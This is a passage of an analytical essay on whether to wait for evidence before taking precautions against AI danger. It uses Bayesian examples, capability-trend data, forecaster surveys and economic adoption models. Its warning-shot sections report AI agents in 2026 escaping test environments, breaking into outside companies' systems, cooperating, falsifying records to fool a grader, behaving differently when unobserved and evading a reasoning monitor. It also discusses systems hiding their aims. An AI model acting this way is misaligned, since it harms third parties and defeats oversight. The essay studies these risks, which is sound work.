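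### What each problem does to the value of waiting

Suppose dangerous systems in the first example have learned to pass the test, and the planner doesn't know. The test then flags 20 percent of them instead of 80, the same share as for safe systems.

| Course of action | Cost the planner expects | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution at once | 10 | 10 |
| Rely on a working test, result at the start | 6.6 | 6.6 |
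| Rely on a working test, result after three years | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Rely on the faulty test, result at the start | 6.6 | 18 |

Slow learning reduces the value of waiting, but the planner can see this and allow for it. A flag that leaves the planner less certain does not reduce that value, because the figure of 6.6 already includes such cases. Confident error is much worse because waiting still looks just as attractive. The planner rejects a precaution costing 10 in favor of a plan that actually costs 18, and getting results faster would not help.

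A planner who applies Bayes' rule correctly can never expect negative learning. The planner expects the test to raise the estimated probability of danger from 10 to 25 percent on average if the system is dangerous, and to lower it to 8 percent on average if the system is safe. A single result may mislead, but on average the results move the estimate towards the truth. A planner who expected the evidence to mislead in a known direction would already have corrected for it.

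An outsider who knows that the test is faulty can expect that, if the system is dangerous, the planner's belief in danger will on average fall to 8 percent instead of rising to 25. More testing makes the error worse. Five tests of a dangerous system would typically give one flag and four clean results, and a planner who trusted them would put the chance of danger at about 0.2 percent.

Planners can guard against this by allowing for the possibility that their methods are flawed. If the planner had allowed a 25 percent chance that the test could not tell dangerous systems from safe ones, the same five results would have left the belief in danger at 2.8 percent, and no number of further clean results could have taken it below 2.7 percent. Lowering it further would have required a different kind of evidence, such as an examination of the system's internal workings. But planners need evidence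 for this doubt, such as signs that systems can tell when they are being tested. Otherwise people could cite negative learning to dismiss any result they disliked, whether reassuring or alarming.

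## How fast evidence about AI danger is accumulating

The planners in the climate models were trying to learn a number that stayed the same. AI systems change between one test and the next, so results go out of date. Suppose that each test has an error with variance σ², and that the true danger shifts at random between tests, with variance q. After many tests, the variance of the planner's estimate settles at

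S = (−q + √(q² + 4qσ²)) / 2.

If σ² is 1 and the danger never changes, a hundred tests reduce the variance to about 0.01, and more tests would reduce it further. If q is 0.1, the variance settles at 0.27. If systems change more between tests, so that q is 0.4, it settles at 0.46. Once the variance has settled, waiting makes the planner no more certain unless the tests become more accurate or more frequent.

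How close AI research is to that point depends on the question. Evidence about what systems can do is much better than evidence about what they tend to do or whether today's safeguards will work on more capable systems.

### What systems can do

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a curve to the models' successes. In simplified form, a model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

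1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 3 hours.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

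The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their current level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are about 3.6 doublings apart, or 13 months of progress at the current pace.

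Such wide intervals make it hard to notice a change of pace. If the doubling time fell from four months to three, the horizon after a year would be 16 times its starting length instead of 8. If measurements could be wrong by a factor of two, it would take about a year to see the difference.

This may be why two sources disagreed in the summer of 2026. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reported that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* had found an earlier acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. Only later releases will show whether a few strong models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

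Access to a company's private evidence may not be enough to reach a clear conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR added that much of the evidence it had seen could be interpreted in several ways.

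Measurement also gets more expensive as models improve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. For models with a horizon ten times as long, the same work would take 32,000 hours. Hiring more people could not shorten it to less than two months, because one specialist needs that long for a single 320-hour task, and the horizon grows by nearly half in that time.

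Some measures of AI capability have misled people. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, in 2024, and it became a standard test for developers. In February 2026 OpenAI said the test was no longer useful. Models had scored higher because they had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the checks that OpenAI audited had lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. Every model that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested for cheating attempted it, so a model that seems to have completed a hard task may have exploited a fault in the task instead.

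Researchers also dispute what the horizons mean. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with records of real work inside AI companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If those ratios stayed constant, AI's performance on real work would be only about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. But Naam found that the gap is growing, in which case the benchmarks exaggerate how fast AI is improving as well as how capable it is.

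Even so, learning about capability looks fairly normal. Researchers publish their data, others find the mistakes within months, and estimates of the pace of progress mostly survive reanalysis. SWE-bench Verified may have caused some negative learning, but OpenAI itself exposed the problem in less than two years.

### What systems tend to do

Evidence that an AI system can break into a network does not show whether it will. Seeing a system behave dangerously is far more informative than not seeing it do so. AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026, and a single case was enough to prove that such escapes happen.

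In a hypothetical example, a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A dangerous system misbehaves in 20 percent of tests and a safe one in 1 percent. One instance of misbehaviour would raise the chance of danger to 69 percent, while one clean result would lower it only to 8.2 percent. Ten independent clean results would lower it to 1.3 percent. Clean results are much weaker evidence if the system can recognise the tests.

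*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. There has also been progress. The same month, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, said that the company now runs monitors in production based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Still, they provide a different kind of evidence from behavioural tests, which is what a planner who distrusts those tests most needs.

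Reassuring evidence about how AI systems behave therefore accumulates slowly. It is also the evidence most likely to produce negative learning, because systems can recognise some tests. Unlike the chemists in the ozone case, however, AI researchers have identified this weakness in their methods and publish work on it.

### Whether safeguards will hold

A test of a safeguard applies to the system tested. At the current pace, the leading models six months later will have a time horizon about three times as long, and the result may not hold for them. Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet, so beliefs about future safeguards rest on extrapolation.

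The record so far gives little reason for confidence in AI safeguards or risk management. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reported that UK AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, and that all of them were vulnerable to techniques for overriding their safeguards. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) said that progress had outpaced several risk management practices.

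AI might also speed up this research. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. Knowledge about safety could keep pace with capability if that result were typical, but the project had a score to improve, and much of safety research is deciding what to score. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI is thus still weak at work that researchers increasingly need, and learning about safeguards remains slower than the growth in capability.

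### What forecasters have learned

Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Experts predicted slower progress than occurred, superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) predicted even slower progress, and only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. Todd dates the first such solution to September 2026.

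Some forecasters now think AI is advancing faster than they predicted. Todd was accused of hype for a March 2025 article arguing that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, and now thinks the article underestimated the pace. Cotra predicted in January 2026 that the leading time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too conservative.

Others changed their views very little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey of the institute's regular panel, in which 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 that they had first answered nine months earlier. On a ten-point scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their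 earlier answer. In the same survey, which opened in April 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80 percent time horizon of any AI model to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Eighteen days after the survey opened, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

A forecaster who used evidence well would sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. Repeated errors in the same direction mean that people were learning too slowly, although they were moving towards the truth. They could discover these mistakes because someone will measure next year's time horizon, but nobody can score a forecast of catastrophe that way.

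In repeated surveys of AI researchers, forecasts of AI capabilities have changed more than estimates of the danger. AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and defends the method in its *FAQ*. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This stability may partly reflect respondents' preference for round numbers. The median also obscures a minority who gave higher probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that on a similar 2023 question, about extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median was 5 percent but the mean was 16.2 percent.

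The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* investigated why people disagree so much about the danger. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent, and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving a 40 percent chance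 of severe harm from AI and the skeptics 30 percent, so a large part of the dispute was about timing.

Under Bayes' rule, this can happen without anyone being unreasonable. Suppose both groups see evidence that they agree is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The concerned group goes from 20 to 71 percent and the skeptics from 0.12 to 1.2 percent. Both have updated correctly, and the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. To move the skeptics from 0.12 to 10 percent, the evidence would have to be about 90 times as likely if catastrophe were coming as if it were not.

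Newer figures are also far apart. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* reported an expert estimate of 2 percent for the chance that an AI-caused catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. Four leading AI models gave a median of 6 percent, with answers ranging from 1.5 to 7.5 percent. The best models now match superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, but that record comes from questions with known answers.

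A government that waits for experts to agree about catastrophe may therefore wait for decades, but part of their disagreement depends on how fast AI progresses, which is easier to observe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 5 percent if it is rapid. Within a few years, people will know whether progress is slow or rapid, even if the skeptics and the worried still disagree about where it leads.

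## Warning shots and whether anyone would respond

Experts may go on disagreeing about the risk of catastrophe for decades, but an accident could change minds much sooner. Many people who favour waiting are relying on such a warning shot, a limited AI incident that reveals a danger before it causes irreparable harm. On this view, weak systems will try dangerous things and fail long before any system can succeed, so governments will see small disasters before large ones and can put off costly precautions until the small ones happen.

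The argument needs four things to be true. Failures must grow gradually with capability rather than jump from harmless to irreparable. Somebody must notice the early ones. Those who notice must recognize them as signs of a larger danger rather than isolated faults. The response must take effect in the time that remains. If each condition had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all four holding would be about 41 percent.

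### What a warning is worth

Suppose, with invented figures, that a planner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI development is heading for a catastrophe. If the danger is real, a warning comes first with probability 0.6. If it is not, a false alarm comes with probability 0.1. The total probability of a warning is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20.

After a warning, the chance of danger is 0.12 / 0.20, or 60 percent. Without one, it is still 0.08 / 0.80, or 10 percent, because four in ten real dangers give no warning.

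Now suppose a precaution costs 10 and the catastrophe costs 40. The precaution prevents the catastrophe if the planner takes it in time. Never taking it has an expected cost of 8. Taking it only after a warning has an expected cost of 0.20 × 10 + 0.08 × 40 = 5.2, so the prospect of a warning is worth 2.8. If half of all warnings, true and false alike, come too late for the precaution to help, the expected cost rises to 6.6 and the value halves to 1.4.

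The table repeats the calculation for worse catastrophes.

| Cost of catastrophe | Act at once | Never act | Act on a warning, all in time | Act on a warning, half too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 60 | 10 | 12 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| 80 | 10 | 16 | 8.4 | 12.2 |

If half of the warnings come too late, the benefit of waiting for a warning rather than never acting falls by half in every row. Late warnings weaken the case for waiting even more when the alternative is acting at once. When the catastrophe causes a loss of 80, waiting for a warning is the best plan if every warning comes in time, but it is worse than acting at once if half of them don't.

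### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that was trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Agents that were supposed to work separately had found ways to cooperate. None of the roughly 1,200 agents alerted OpenAI's staff, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

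Other companies then reported similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests, and it later found a fourth case. In August CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* described a similar incident at Meta. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions in the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that case had deliberately given the model internet access.

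The first condition is gradual growth, and here the record partly supports those who would wait. OpenAI traces the cheating back to simpler behaviour, such as a program from a decade ago that circled the course in a boat-racing game to collect points instead of finishing the race. More capable models found more elaborate ways to cheat. People who had followed this research had some warning of the cheating, but not of its scale.

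Detection was much worse. An OpenAI team saw some of the forbidden behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know its significance, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own models. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. Anthropic's fourth case dated from January, but the company found it only in August because its first search had missed a set of records.

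Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was also wrong. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, saying that a contractor had mistakenly left the tests connected to the internet and that the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. Anthropic corrected this explanation in September, in a fuller assessment which found that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. Mythos 5 was the worst case. When researchers replayed its run with clearer signs that the systems were real, it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

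The September assessment concludes that this behaviour was more severe than anything Anthropic had reported before, but not a new kind of misalignment. Each incident involved one copy of a model pursuing its assigned task, without coordination or attempts to hide its actions. Anthropic also acknowledges that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did better, but they took the harmful action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how they would behave in a real one.

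### Who acted, and how quickly

The companies acted first. OpenAI paused some of its training on models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its report on 26 August, its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold, though other work was slowly resuming. It also changed its rules so that staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that it lifted that pause after setting new rules for testers and assigning 150 product engineers to focus mainly on security. Both companies also said they supported pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance.

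OpenAI and Anthropic also let in outside investigators. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices, and Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an investigation lasting at least eight weeks. These were real responses, made at some expense and within weeks, but they were voluntary, so the same executives could reverse them just as quickly.

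On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to report incidents and to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown, suspension or shutdown. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the penalties at up to $20 million per violation.

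Rep. Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), said the bill was motivated by the OpenAI incident and by the Commerce Department's need to use an export law, "awkwardly", to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities. The release blamed the incident on GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part, but OpenAI's later investigation found that an unreleased model had driven most of it. OpenAI was able to stop its agents and began doing so the day its security alert led it to investigate, but it had lacked an earlier alarm that reached the right people. A kill switch is of little use until a company knows it needs one, though the bill's reporting rules might help with that.

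Progress then slowed. In August, Lieu said in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that further break-ins had made the bill urgent. By mid-September, senators had proposals for a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and other safety rules, but no timetable for voting on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Everett and Gold judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the midterm elections had essentially gone. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass his kill switch bill quickly (Mark, 2026, *AI kill switch bill is dead*). In late November, eighteen weeks after the House bill was introduced, Lieu was hoping to pass it in the short session before the new Congress (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*). At the pace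 METR measured that month, the length of task that AI could complete would more than double in eighteen weeks.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, did not need a new statute to investigate. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, as Curi first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's reporting, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The demands could produce evidence that outsiders have never seen. But the investigation concerns possible harm to consumers, not whether a company should train its next model.

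*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little from warnings. It models a race in which a disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally. Learning that the disaster would be worse makes both positions less attractive by the same amount, so it gives neither side a reason to slow down. A warning changes the race only if it leads to something that alters the payoffs, such as legal liability. OpenAI's pause does not fit the model very well, but no rival shared its losses from the accident, in which the agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems and damaged its reputation. The model is more persuasive about a danger that threatens everyone, because a company then gains less by being the one that stops.

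### Whether the incidents were warnings at all

In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, Gwern objects that people have to infer that an event is a warning shot and can't simply observe it. By definition nothing terrible happened, so anyone who doubts the danger can call the event a minor fault that engineers will soon fix. Gwern's example is Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot persona that threatened users in 2023. People joked about it because it couldn't carry out its threats.

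The same incident can leave both sides of such a dispute roughly where they were, as the updating example shows. There, a warning raised the estimated chance of danger from 20 to 60 percent because false alarms were rare. Someone who thinks this kind of incident would happen 40 percent of the time even if there were no danger of catastrophe should move only from 20 to 27 percent. Someone who agrees that false alarms are rare but began at 90 percent should move only to 98 percent.

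Something like this happened in 2026, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought it matched what people worried about AI had long predicted, on more levels than even he had expected. The security expert Marcus Hutchins, in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saw OpenAI's announcement as publicity first and an admission of fault second. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

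A better argument for skeptics than the charge of publicity is that the models were taking hacking tests without the safeguards that protect released products. When OpenAI later ran a similar test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. The incidents are therefore rather weak evidence about the products most people use, but better evidence about what happens inside AI companies, where the newest models often run with fewer protections. A loss of control could well begin there, so the incidents are hard to dismiss as false alarms.

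### Getting used to near misses

A harmless incident can even make people less careful. In the example, a warning should raise the estimated danger to 60 percent, but a planner who records only that no catastrophe followed will act as if there had been no warning and lower the estimate to 10 percent. Gwern connects this mistake to the "normalization of deviance", sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organization comes to accept faults it once considered unacceptable.

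Vaughan developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. Engineers had found a damaged O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and more damage after several later flights, although the design allowed for none. But every shuttle returned safely, and managers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in writing that the joint could cause a catastrophe. The company worked on a repair while the flights continued.

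On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather, and their managers overruled them. Data that would have supported the engineers already existed. According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or lower, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones. The discussion that evening concentrated on flights with damage, and the effect of temperature was not obvious from those flights alone. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

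NASA detected warnings for years but misread them and did not halt flights to make repairs. It learned only after the disaster killed seven people, when it grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joint. AI developers have so far done better in one respect, since OpenAI halted some of its training after an incident in which nobody died. Pausing will be harder after the fifth or tenth such incident, when it will cost just as much but the event will no longer be news.

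*Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people respond badly to shocks unless they are already worried and prepared. The House bill offers modest support for this. Its sponsors could hardly have developed such a proposal from scratch in two days, so they had probably already been preparing something like it.

### Systems that hide their aims

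All of this assumes that dangerous systems misbehave where people can see them. A system might instead behave well until it could resist correction. Suppose that half of the dangerous cases in the updating example are like this, and that they produce a warning 10 percent of the time, the same rate as harmless systems. The absence of a warning then lowers the chance of danger from 20 percent to 15 percent, rather than to 10 percent, and hidden cases make up about 70 percent of the remaining danger.

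Some researchers expect plenty of warnings anyway, because early systems would be bad at hiding and some would try too soon. The 2026 incidents are consistent with that. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases. In the OpenAI incident, agents tried to falsify records of their own actions, but they were trying to fool an automated grader, and human investigators noticed.

Less reassuringly, the Anthropic assessment found that Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. One of the company's new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed that incident because the reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. Anthropic does not describe this as deliberate deception, and a model that is merely wrong can also mislead a monitor. But developers now train new models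 to avoid the behaviour that revealed dangerous tendencies in older ones. If incidents become rare in 2027, a count of them will not show whether the training removed those tendencies or only their visible signs.

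## Learning about AI by waiting, by using it, or both

In 2026, AI companies learned by building and testing their agents that the agents would break into other organizations' systems. They would not have learned this by waiting. In the deployment example, however, the case for holding back assumed that research would show whether a system was safe even if nobody used it.

Economists who model AI regulation differ in whether they assume people learn about AI's dangers by waiting or by doing (building or using the technology). This difference is a large part of why some recommend slower adoption and others faster.

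### When time alone reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" reveals them at a random date, after 1/λ years on average, and the timing does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Sectors that have not switched suffer no damage, and some of the others can switch back at once. The rest suffer the damage permanently.

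As long as no disaster happens, the planner becomes more optimistic. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, it changes at the rate −λμ(1 − μ). This is simpler in terms of odds:

μ / (1 − μ) = initial odds × e^(−λt).

If the new technology suits every sector equally well, a sector should switch when

Qₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ / (ρ − gₒ) + (m − 1) × Qₙ / (ρ − gₙ)].

Here Qₒ and Qₙ are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, gₒ and gₙ are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. η is the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, and m is the yearly damage as a multiple of Qₙ. The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. The right side is the chance per year that a disaster strikes and the sector cannot switch back, multiplied by the present value of everything it would then lose.

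In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster is initially 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. It would leave half of the sectors that had switched to the new technology unable to switch back, and do yearly damage of between one and five times their output. The discount rate is 4 percent, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, and the two technologies are equally good at the start. The table gives the share of sectors that should have switched if the new technology grows by 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year.

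| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Adoption at 2.6% growth | Adoption at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | All | 58% |

Adoption is gradual because the sectors with the least potential damage switch first, while the others wait until a disaster looks less likely. The sectors that wait give up a year of extra output, but they learn just as much as they would by switching.

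The last column is surprising. Faster growth leads to slightly more adoption after 20 years, because the new technology is further ahead of the old one, but to much less after 30 years. Damage in the model is proportional to what the technology can do, so a technology that improves quickly would also do more and more harm to the sectors locked into it. And when the future is so much richer than the present, delaying adoption by a few years gives up little by comparison.

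This result depends on damage growing with capability. In their online appendix, Acemoglu and Lensman repeat the example with fixed damages and find that faster growth then speeds up adoption, and that adoption is much quicker overall. They think proportional damage fits AI better, which is plausible for misuse such as hacking. The model also requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, so at a discount rate of 4 percent it doesn't apply to an AI boom with growth of 10 percent a year.

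The slow pace also depends heavily on λ, so the decades in the table are not a forecast for AI. If a disaster took two years to arrive on average instead of 20, all sectors should switch in under 12 years at the lower growth rate, because a short period without a disaster would be much stronger evidence of safety.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology faster than the planner would, because they ignore part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, a company counts only 2 of the 4 units of damage its sector would suffer. After 30 years at the lower growth rate, about 92 percent of sectors would have adopted the technology, compared with the best share of 29 percent. One remedy they consider is to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

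They defend the assumption about learning by saying that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. But they acknowledge that early adoption might teach people something or add to the risk, and they leave both possibilities for later work.

### When only use reveals the danger

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the possibility that regulators can learn about harms only from real use. A laboratory study might measure how an AI tutor affects a student's homework, but not how schools and students will adapt to it over several years. The model in the paper's January 2024 draft has two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted it, rising from zero with no adoption to 100% with full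 adoption.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period but also does damage of 4 if the technology is harmful, and the second period counts 0.9 times as much as the first. Let μ be the chance that the technology is harmful. A planner who can learn nothing should adopt if 1 − 4μ is positive, which is true when μ is below 0.25.

If adoption is reversible, adopting everywhere now also tells the planner whether to continue. It is worth

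(1 − 4μ) + 0.9 × (1 − μ) = 1.9 − 4.9μ,

which is positive up to a μ of 0.39. At 0.3, for example, the planner accepts an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period for an expected gain of 0.63 in the second. (A formula printed in the draft would put this cutoff at 0.61, but that does not follow from the payoffs.)

If adoption is irreversible, bad news helps only those who have not yet adopted. Suppose the planner adopts a share x now and moves to full adoption if no bad news comes. This is worth

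x(1 − 4μ) + 0.9 × [(1 − 4μ) + 3μ × x(1 − x)].

The last term is the value of learning. The planner discovers harm with probability μx and then avoids a net loss of 3 on the remaining share, 1 − x. This term is zero with no adoption, because the planner learns nothing, and also with full adoption, because the planner can no longer act on what it learns. Full adoption in the first period is best only if μ is at most 0.15.

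The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period. In the last column, one period of waiting reveals the truth for certain, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% | None |
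| 27% | None | Full | 45% | None |
| 35% | None | Full | None | None |
| 45% | None | None | None | None |

When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn from use makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a moderately pessimistic one more willing to allow adoption. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 27 percent would allow no adoption if there were nothing to learn, but should let 45 percent of users adopt the technology to find out whether it is harmful. Learning by waiting, by contrast, either leaves first-period adoption unchanged or reduces it.

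*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that unless people are already very worried, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about the harms during it. That exception matters for catastrophes, because Gans is mostly concerned with harms from which a society can recover, such as misinformation, lost jobs and threats to cybersecurity. If the damage in the example were 100 instead of 4, learning from reversible use would raise the acceptable chance of harm only from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. If use were irreversible, full adoption would be right only if the chance of harm were no more than about 0.5 percent. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 percent should therefore refuse in every case.

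Whether AI fits Gans's assumption also depends on what counts as use. Developers can measure a model's hacking ability before they release it, but not before they build it. A ban on release would let this testing continue, while a ban on training more capable models would limit it to models no more capable than today's. Testing is also not always a safe substitute for use, as the 2026 incidents showed.

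### What a small pilot can teach

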